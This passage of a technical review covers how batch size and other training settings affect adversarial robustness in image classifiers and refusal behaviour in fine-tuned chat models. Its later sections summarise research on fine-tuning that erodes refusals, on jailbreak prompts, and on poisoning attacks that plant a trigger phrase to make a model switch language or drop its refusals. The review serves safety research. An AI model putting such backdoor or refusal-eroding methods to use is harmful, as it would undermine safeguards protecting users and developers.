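Cutting η from 0.1 to 0.01 immediately reduces this quantity at least tenfold, which fits the brief improvement in robustness. But the cut also lets training settle in sharper regions. With momentum κ = 0.9, the stability limit on curvature, 2(1 + κ)/η, rises from 38 to 380. In Xu and Zhang's CIFAR-10 experiment, the largest eigenvalues grew about fourfold over the next 50 epochs and the gradient noise roughly doubled. The quantity therefore grew again while robustness on test images declined.

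In ordinary training, both curvature and noise fell almost to zero after the second cut. A network that fits every clean image perfectly has almost no gradient left on each image, so the gradients barely vary between batches. In adversarial training, most images keep some loss, so the gradients can continue to vary. Sabelli (2026), in *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, proves a related difference in a simpler model, least squares. No constant learning rate guarantees steady progress towards the best solution in adversarial least squares, but such a rate exists for ordinary least squares without noise in the answers.

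Because γ is proportional to 1/B, the scatter term again depends mainly on the ratio η/B. However, another term in the limit grows as the scatter shrinks, so the theory does not determine the best batch size. Xu and Zhang made their main measurements at a batch size of 128 and varied it only in supplementary experiments.

### Batch sizes from 128 to 1,024

Gowal and colleagues compared four batch sizes. They trained on CIFAR-10 both alone and with 500,000 extra unlabelled images, which a separate classifier had labelled. The learning rate was 0.1 for batch sizes up to 256 and rose in proportion to batch size above that. Each cell shows accuracy on clean test images, then accuracy under a set of strong attacks that included parts of AutoAttack.

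| Batch size | Learning rate | CIFAR-10 only | With extra images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.1 | 84.85% / 50.80% | 90.13% / 56.71% |
| 256 | 0.1 | 83.39% / 50.74% | 90.71% / 57.57% |
| 512 | 0.2 | 83.31% / 51.68% | 90.96% / 57.75% |
| 1,024 | 0.4 | 83.54% / 50.60% | 90.93% / 58.41% |

On CIFAR-10 alone, a batch size of 512 beat 128 by 0.88 points of robust accuracy. The comparison slightly favours 512, because its figure is the better of two runs and the figure for 128 is an average of ten. Runs at 128 typically differed from their average by 0.23 points. With that much variation, picking the better of two runs adds only about 0.13 points on average, so most of the difference would remain without this advantage. But robust accuracy dropped by more than a point at 1,024, and with so few runs it is hard to tell whether 512 is a real optimum.

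The result with extra images is firmer. The figure for batch size 1,024 is a ten-run average, so the selection method favoured the smaller batches, but 1,024 still did better by at least 0.66 points. Min found that more distinct text also favoured larger batches in language models. In both cases, more varied data may reduce overfitting and therefore the benefit of small-batch noise.

In these experiments, batch size affects both the noise and the adversarial examples the network learns from. Adversarial training commonly recomputes the mean and variance for batch normalization from the attacked images during the inner loop, so the attack on one image depends on the others in its batch.

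Stutz and colleagues report that a batch size below their usual 128 made an adversarially trained ResNet-18 more robust, which seems to contradict the advantage Gowal and colleagues found for 512. Early stopping may explain the difference. Gowal and colleagues always kept the best version of a network, whereas Stutz and colleagues normally tested the last one, after robust overfitting had set in. A smaller batch could have reduced this overfitting without raising the network's peak robustness.

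This more robust small-batch network did not look flatter in plots of the loss. Stutz and colleagues also measured flatness numerically by moving each layer's weights in random directions by up to half the norm of that layer's weights, attacking the images again and averaging the rise in loss. Across all their networks, this measure had a correlation of 0.85 with the loss under attack, and it rose as robust overfitting progressed. The correlation was only 0.54 when they searched for the worst direction instead of averaging over random ones. They found no correlation between robustness and the largest Hessian eigenvalue, which they could change from 1,990 to 505 or 7,936 just by rescaling the weights.

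Flatness predicted the loss under attack better than it predicted the number of mistakes. Label smoothing, for example, nearly halved the average rise in loss, from 1.21 to 0.65, but lowered the error under attack only from 62.8% to 61.2%. Much of the change was in how confident the network was in its wrong answers.

### Thousands of images per update

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Distributed Adversarial Training to Robustify Deep Neural Networks at Scale*, trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 30 epochs, first on 6 GPUs with a batch size of 512, then on 36 GPUs with a batch size of 3,072. The larger batch reduced the number of updates from about 75,000 to 12,500. Some of the large-batch runs used layer-wise learning rates, as in LARS. The tests used ε = 2/255.

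| Training attack | Batch size | Layer-wise rates | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-step PGD | 512 | No | 62.70% | 40.38% | 37.46% | 6,022 |
| Four-step PGD | 3,072 | No | 57.09% | 34.02% | 30.98% | 1,932 |
| Four-step PGD | 3,072 | Yes | 63.75% | 38.45% | 36.04% | 1,960 |
| FGSM | 512 | No | 58.99% | 40.78% | 37.18% | 1,544 |
| FGSM | 3,072 | No | 55.04% | 35.03% | 32.16% | 1,080 |
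| FGSM | 3,072 | Yes | 58.02% | 40.27% | 36.02% | 1,109 |

Without layer-wise learning rates, the larger batch reduced the PGD-trained network's accuracy under AutoAttack by 6.5 points. About half of that drop came from lower clean accuracy. The rest came from greater vulnerability to the attack, because only 54% of the images the network classified correctly when clean were still classified correctly under attack, compared with 60% at a batch size of 512. Layer-wise rates recovered all the lost clean accuracy and about five of the 6.5 points lost under attack.

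The gap in robustness was therefore mostly a matter of training settings, though the small-batch baseline did not get the layer-wise rates.

Zhang and colleagues also proved a limit on how far training is from a point where the gradient is zero. Leaving out constants and the error from compressing gradients, it is:

1/√T + σ/√B + (error of the inner attack)

Here T is the number of updates, B the total batch size and σ the standard deviation of the gradient noise. If training processes a fixed number of examples N, then T = N/B, so a larger batch raises the first term and lowers the second. Their sum is smallest at B = σ√N, so the best batch size increases with longer training and noisier gradients. The third term does not depend on the number of devices. The limit concerns progress on the training data, so it does not cover robust overfitting.

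The speedup depended heavily on the length of the attack. Six times as many processors made PGD training 3.1 times faster but FGSM training only 1.4 times faster, because communication took nearly 15 minutes per epoch in both cases. A faster network reduced that to 15 seconds. Compressing the gradients to 8 bits cut communication time by about a third. It lowered accuracy under PGD by only half a point, but clean accuracy fell from 63.8% to 56.5%.

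With 500,000 extra images, Zhang and colleagues could use far larger batches on CIFAR-10. A ResNet-18 trained with batches of 24,576 reached 87.0% clean accuracy and 45.2% under AutoAttack, though they report no small-batch run of the same network. A wide ResNet trained with batches of 1,536 reached 58.4% under AutoAttack, compared with 59.5% for a published small-batch network of the same design. They say the extra data made up for most of the updates lost by using larger batches.

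### Adversarial examples as an aid to large batches

Adversarial examples can also be used to raise clean accuracy at very large batch sizes. In *Concurrent Adversarial Learning for Large-Batch Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2021) trained ResNet-50 on clean images and on versions altered by a one-step attack, with separate batch normalization for each.

Even a one-step attack doubles the time per update, because the network must compute the attack before the gradient for its weights. Adding processors doesn't remove this wait. Liu and colleagues avoided it by preparing each batch's adversarial examples one update early, using slightly outdated weights, while other processors worked on the current update. At a batch size of about 32,000, training took 677 seconds with this method, compared with 1,191 for the version that waits and 622 for ordinary training. The outdated weights didn't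 visibly reduce accuracy, which was the same for both adversarial versions at every batch size.

The next table shows accuracy on clean ImageNet images after 90 epochs, with approximate batch sizes.

| Training | 1,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 | 96,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.9% | 76.6% | 75.3% | 74.3% |
| Data augmentation | 77.5% | 76.9% | 75.6% | 74.3% |
| Adversarial examples | 77.4% | 77.3% | 76.2% | 75.3% |
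| Both | 78.5% | 78.3% | 77.3% | 76.2% |

With 96,000 images per batch, 90 epochs of training contain only about 1,200 updates. At this batch size, adversarial examples raised accuracy by a full percentage point, while data augmentation alone no longer helped. Combining the two methods brought the network's accuracy above 75.9%, the target in MLPerf, an industry speed benchmark.

But adversarial examples also helped by half a point at the smallest batch size, so the gap between batch sizes of 1,000 and 96,000 shrank only from 2.6 points to 2.1. The attack accounts for only part of the gain. With the size of the change to the images set to zero, the same procedure reached 74.6% at 96,000, so altering the images added about 0.7 points. Liu and colleagues were aiming at clean accuracy, and their main results do not include accuracy under attack.

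### Recent runs with shorter attacks

Adversarial training of a much larger model can use small batches. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) describes adversarial fine-tuning of a vision-language model with 20 billion parameters on four processors. Each batch held 24 samples, and the attack took two steps. The 9,000 updates used 216,000 samples, about a sixth of one pass through ImageNet. The paper attributes these choices to the large size of the model's embeddings and the wish to finish quickly.

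*Generalist++* (2025) likewise says that the computation required still limits adversarial training on large datasets, and cuts the attack from ten steps to three for its ImageNet experiments. Gowal and colleagues warn, however, that without special care, training with fewer than seven steps often hides a network's gradients from the attacker, making the network look more robust than it is.

### When the attack's own batch size distorts the test

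Testers usually attack many images at once to save time, and the number they attack together can change the result. *Generating Adversarial Samples in Mini-Batches May Be Detrimental To Adversarial Robustness*, by Timothy Redgrave and Colton Crum, measured this effect on four image classifiers already trained on ImageNet. In the worst case, PGD fooled the same InceptionV3 network on 94.5% of images when attacking them one at a time and on 85.5% when attacking them in batches of 128.

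Redgrave and Crum blame the usual practice of averaging the loss over the batch. With N images whose losses are ℓᵢ:

average loss = (1/N) · Σ ℓᵢ, so the gradient for image i = (1/N) · ∇ℓᵢ

Averaging the loss over a batch of 128 makes each image's gradient 1/128 of what it would be alone. Summing the losses instead stopped large batches from weakening the attack.

In exact arithmetic, the averaging should make no difference. FGSM uses only the sign of each pixel's gradient, and dividing by 128 does not change the sign. The other attacks tested limit the overall length of the change and divide the gradient by its length, which cancels the factor 1/N. The harm must therefore come from the way computers handle very small numbers.

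A 16-bit number cannot represent anything between 0 and about 0.00000006. It can represent a pixel's gradient of 0.000001, but dividing that gradient by a batch size of 128 rounds it to zero, and the attack does not change the pixel. In line with this, Redgrave and Crum found that at large batch sizes, 16-bit attacks with summed losses often beat 32-bit attacks with averaged ones. 32-bit numbers go down to about 10⁻⁴⁵, so rounding to zero should matter only for gradients that are already extremely small.

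Many programs add a tiny constant to the gradient's length to avoid dividing by zero, and this can cause trouble much sooner. If the constant is 10⁻⁸ and the gradient's length is 10⁻⁷, the attack takes a step 91% as long as intended. Averaging over 128 images shortens the gradient to about 8 × 10⁻¹⁰, and the step shrinks to 7% of its intended length. This may be why batching weakened attacks that limit the perturbation's overall length more than those that limit the change to each pixel.

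Both problems are worst for very confident networks, whose gradients are smallest. Attacking in large batches could therefore add to the distortion that differences in confidence already cause. Testers can check for this by repeating the attack on some of the images one at a time.

The factor 1/N does not cancel in an attack that simply adds a multiple of the gradient to the image, as Liu and colleagues write theirs. If a program computed that gradient from a loss averaged over a batch of 128, each image would change by 1/128 of the intended amount.

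Redgrave and Crum warn that the same error could weaken adversarial training, because the network would learn from adversarial examples that are too easy, but they did not train any networks to test this. They also point out that replacing the average with a sum during training would require retuning the learning rate and other settings. A program can avoid this by using the sum in the inner loop, which needs only the gradient's direction, and the average in the outer loop, where the gradient's size determines the size of the update.

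## Batch size and safety behaviour in fine-tuned language models

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, such as those for help with fraud. Users often fine-tune these models, which means training them further on a smaller dataset for a particular purpose. Fine-tuning can weaken the refusals even when the new data contain nothing harmful. In most published comparisons, smaller batches weakened refusals more, but the models trained with them also received more updates.

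### The 2023 comparison

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Meta's open model Llama-2-7b-Chat on harmless data for one epoch, using the recommended batch size of 128 and learning rate of 0.00002. They gave the model 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 score the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5. The share of answers with the worst score rose from 0.3% to 16.1% after training on Alpaca, a set of about 50,000 instructions with answers, and from 0.6% to 12.1% after training on Dolly, a smaller set of the same kind.

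Qi and colleagues repeated the Alpaca experiment with batch sizes of 16, 32 and 64 and with a higher learning rate of 0.00005. Smaller batches and the higher rate generally led to more harmful answers. The researchers suggested that larger, less stable updates had pushed the model further from its safety training.

Each run lasted one epoch, which is about 390 updates at a batch size of 128 and 3,100 at 16. The small-batch model therefore had eight times as many chances to move away from its original weights. How far it moved depends on the optimizer, which was AdamW. When noise dominates the gradient, Adam's average step is proportional to η√B, as the earlier calculation showed, and an epoch of N examples has N/B steps. The average movement over an epoch is therefore proportional to:

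η√B · N/B = Nη/√B

The random part of the movement also shrinks as 1/√B. Each update adds a random step of about η, and N/B random steps add up to about η√(N/B). The table applies this to 14,400 examples, roughly the size of the Dolly dataset.

| Batch size | Learning rate | Updates | Movement, relative to the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.00002 | 900 | 1 |
| 64 | 0.00002 | 225 | 1/2 |
| 256 | 0.00002 | 56 | 1/4 |
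| 16 | 0.000005 | 900 | 1/4 |

By this estimate, raising the batch size from 16 to 256 has the same effect as cutting the learning rate to a quarter. Comparing batch sizes at a fixed learning rate and number of epochs may therefore be little more than comparing learning rates.

### Better settings, fewer unsafe answers

In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) tested a wider range of settings. Their main experiments fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly with batch sizes of 16, 64 and 256, learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.00005, and gradients accumulated over 1 to 20 passes per update. They also tested a smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B, with batch sizes of 16 and 32 and much lower learning rates. To check that the gentler settings had not simply taught the model less, they trained for more epochs and measured how well it answered ordinary questions.

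With the default settings, the 7-billion-parameter model gave unsafe answers to 83 of 520 harmful requests (15.96%). With the best settings found, it gave 24 (4.62%), and the quality of its ordinary answers was slightly higher. On Alpaca, tuning the settings reduced unsafe answers from 18.46% to 8.08%. Larger batches, lower learning rates and more accumulated passes all helped, but the results for individual batch sizes appear only in a plot. The drop from 15.96% to 4.62% came from choosing several settings together, so it does not measure the effect of batch size alone.

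The accumulation test also tests batch size, because two processors each handled 8 examples by default, and accumulating 20 passes gives an effective batch size of 320. Longer training did not equalize the number of updates. Five epochs of Dolly at a batch size of 256 contain about 280 updates, compared with 900 in a single epoch at a batch size of 16.

The safety test was crude, since it counted an answer as safe if it contained any of a list of phrases such as "I cannot". But ratings by GPT-4o also improved, as did results on other models. The next table compares default and tuned settings after fine-tuning on Dolly, and includes jailbreak prompts, which wrap a harmful request in text meant to get around the model's refusals.

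| Model | Unsafe answers to plain harmful requests | Unsafe answers to jailbreak prompts | Score on harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 7 billion parameters | 16.0% to 4.6% | 57.5% to 48.9% | 80.5 to 74.8 |
| Qwen, 3 billion | 63.5% to 13.3% | 83.1% to 66.7% | 88.6 to 80.0 |
| Phi, 3 billion | 49.0% to 18.3% | 80.0% to 65.7% | 82.9 to 77.6 |

Tuning removed more than 60% of the unsafe answers to plain requests but at most 20% of the unsafe answers to jailbreak prompts. The tuned models also did worse on harmless prompts, so some of the improvement may come from the models refusing too readily.

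### Staying close to the original weights

When a network starts from random weights, moving far from them does no obvious harm, and Hoffer and colleagues thought it might help. But a chat model's starting weights already contain its safety training. Kim and colleagues found that fine-tuned models gave more unsafe answers when their weights had moved further from the original ones. When they added random noise to the original model's weights, the model stopped refusing unsafe requests at a noise level that had only begun to affect its ordinary answers. Averaging a fine-tuned model's weights equally with the original ones reduced the share of unsafe answers to below 3%.

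These results support distance as an explanation, and other evidence suggests that small batches are not harmful in themselves. With a batch size of 8 and the default learning rate, a method that averages the weights during training gave only 2.70% unsafe answers on Dolly, fewer than the best tuned model. The method keeps a running average:

new average = m · old average + (1 − m) · current weights

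It is unclear why this worked. With m = 0.25, the original model's share of the average falls below one in a million after ten updates, so the formula as printed would preserve almost none of the original model. The experiment may have used a different procedure. Either way, the result shows that a model fine-tuned with small batches can keep most of its refusals.

Kim and colleagues say the benefit of large batches is consistent with research on images. But two of the papers they cite for this, one by Goyal and colleagues and the other titled *Revisiting Small Batch Training for Deep Neural Networks*, measured ordinary accuracy, and the second favoured small batches. In the 2018 experiments, image classifiers trained with large batches were less robust. None of these results can be used to predict how fine-tuning will affect refusals, because an image classifier trained from scratch has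 no earlier safety training to lose.

### Learning rate, updates and chance

The learning rate has a clearer effect on safety than the batch size. Kim and colleagues found that at a learning rate of 0.00005, the share of unsafe answers stayed high however long training lasted. At 0.00002, it fell from 15.56% to 8.56% with more epochs, so more updates do not always lead to more unsafe answers.

Other experiments found different effects from longer training. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two models on Dolly and Alpaca for five epochs at a batch size of 64. After the first epoch, harmfulness either rose or stayed level. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) examines a different problem, in which training on a narrow task such as writing insecure code makes a model misbehave in unrelated areas. The misbehaviour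 appeared after the model had nearly finished learning the task. Stopping early prevented it while keeping an average of 93% of the task performance.

Smaller batches do not always harm safety more. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) reports that harm was greater at smaller batch sizes in a one-epoch test on mixed data, but peaked at batch sizes between 10 and 20 when the training set had only 100 examples. In the second test, the smallest batches led to the most updates, so the number of updates cannot explain the peak.

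The choice of data can matter more than any of these settings. Kim and colleagues found no unsafe answers after fine-tuning on 15,000 examples from ORCA, another instruction dataset, but 15.96% of answers were unsafe after fine-tuning on about as many examples from Dolly. Fraser and colleagues kept the questions in Dolly and Alpaca but replaced the answers with the model's own. Harmfulness was much lower with the same training settings.

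The random seed can also change how often a fine-tuned model complies with harmful requests. In the most extreme case Fraser and colleagues found, two runs with identical settings but different seeds complied with 73% and 82% of these requests. A nine-point difference between single runs at two batch sizes could therefore be due to chance. Choosing the best of many runs, as Kim and colleagues did, also favours runs that scored well by chance.

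A better test would fine-tune a model from several seeds at batch sizes of 16 and 256, then repeat the large-batch runs with four times the learning rate. If the difference in refusals disappeared, batch size probably mattered only because it changed how far the weights moved. Runs with equal numbers of updates would help show whether gradient noise had a separate effect. The batch size used to serve a finished model is a different setting, but *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (2026) reports that it also occasionally changes whether the model refuses.

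### Malicious examples within a batch

An attacker can poison a model's training data by planting examples that make the model misbehave when a prompt contains a particular trigger phrase and act normally otherwise. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments that pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on poisoned data. About 250 planted documents affected all the models similarly, even though the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

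They also tested whether it matters how the planted examples are grouped. They resumed pretraining a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model from its halfway point, with 1,024 sequences per batch. The planted behaviour was a switch from English to German. Planted examples made up 10%, 25% or 50% of each affected batch, and affected batches came at every update, every second update or every fifth update.

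Once the model had seen the same number of planted examples, it made little difference how often the batches containing them appeared. The share of planted examples within those batches mattered somewhat more, and at higher shares the model needed more of them to learn the behaviour. Souly and colleagues suggest that learning it takes a certain number of successive updates. A thousand planted examples are spread over about ten updates at a share of 10%, but only two at 50%.

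They expect this effect to be unimportant in realistic attacks, where planted examples are rare. For instance, if the 13-billion-parameter model's 260 billion training tokens were split into batches of 4 million, 250 planted documents would come to about one per 260 batches. With batches of 16 million, there would be about one per 65, so two would still seldom fall in the same batch. However, a larger batch would average each planted document with more clean text. The experiments do not show whether that weakens the attack, because each used a single batch size.

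Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, at a batch size of 32, on data that taught it to drop its refusals when the trigger appeared. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of planted examples, even when the total data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, which meant about a hundred times as many updates. The learning rate mattered more than the amount of data. In a language-switching test on GPT-3.5 Turbo, reducing the learning rate to a sixteenth of its value raised the number of planted examples needed from 20 to 90.

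### Pretraining batch size and adversarial prompts

No published study appears to have varied the batch size in pretraining and then measured how well the models resist adversarial prompts. The closest is *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026), which varied the pretraining data and the random seed. The study took models with 1 billion parameters, pretrained on 25 datasets with three seeds each, and gave each model the same safety training with two further seeds. Each of the 150 resulting models then answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times.

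The correlation between which prompts got past one model's refusals and which got past another's averaged 0.984 when the models shared a pretraining run and differed only in the seed for safety training. It was 0.811 for separate pretraining runs on the same data, and 0.779 when the data differed as well. Two models can therefore have different weaknesses even if their developers used the same data and settings. Among pairs with different pretraining seeds, the most effective of 91 jailbreak templates was the same for both models only 27% of the time.

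How often a model gave in depended more on the data. The dataset accounted for 49% of the variance between models, the pretraining run for 32% and the safety-training seed for 19%, though all three estimates are uncertain. Chance differences could therefore easily be mistaken for an effect of batch size. If two models share a dataset but no seeds, the variance of the difference between them is 2 × (32% + 19%), or 102% of the total variance, so chance alone would typically separate them by about one standard deviation, as measured across all 150 models. With three pretraining runs per batch size and two safety-training seeds per run, the typical chance difference would still be about half a standard deviation.

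Comparisons of existing models cannot show how batch size affects safety. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025) reports that small models trained on more tokens tended to resist simple attacks better, but not more advanced ones. However, these models differ in many other ways, and the number of training tokens does not determine the batch size. The paper also reports that small models resisted jailbreaks in less common languages mainly because they knew those languages poorly, so a model can look safe because it has learned too little to follow the attacker's instructions.

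In the missing experiment, researchers would pretrain one model design on the same text at several batch sizes, for example 0.5, 4 and 16 million tokens, with several seeds for each. They would have to tune the learning rate and Adam's averaging times separately at each size, since Marek and colleagues found that large batches are more sensitive to both. They would then give every model identical safety training and test it on plain harmful requests, jailbreak prompts and harmless questions. Comparing models at equal pretraining loss as well as equal token counts would help distinguish resistance to attacks from incomplete learning. Researchers should also adapt some attacks to each model, because Chang and colleagues' results suggest that a template chosen on one model will often miss another's worst weakness.
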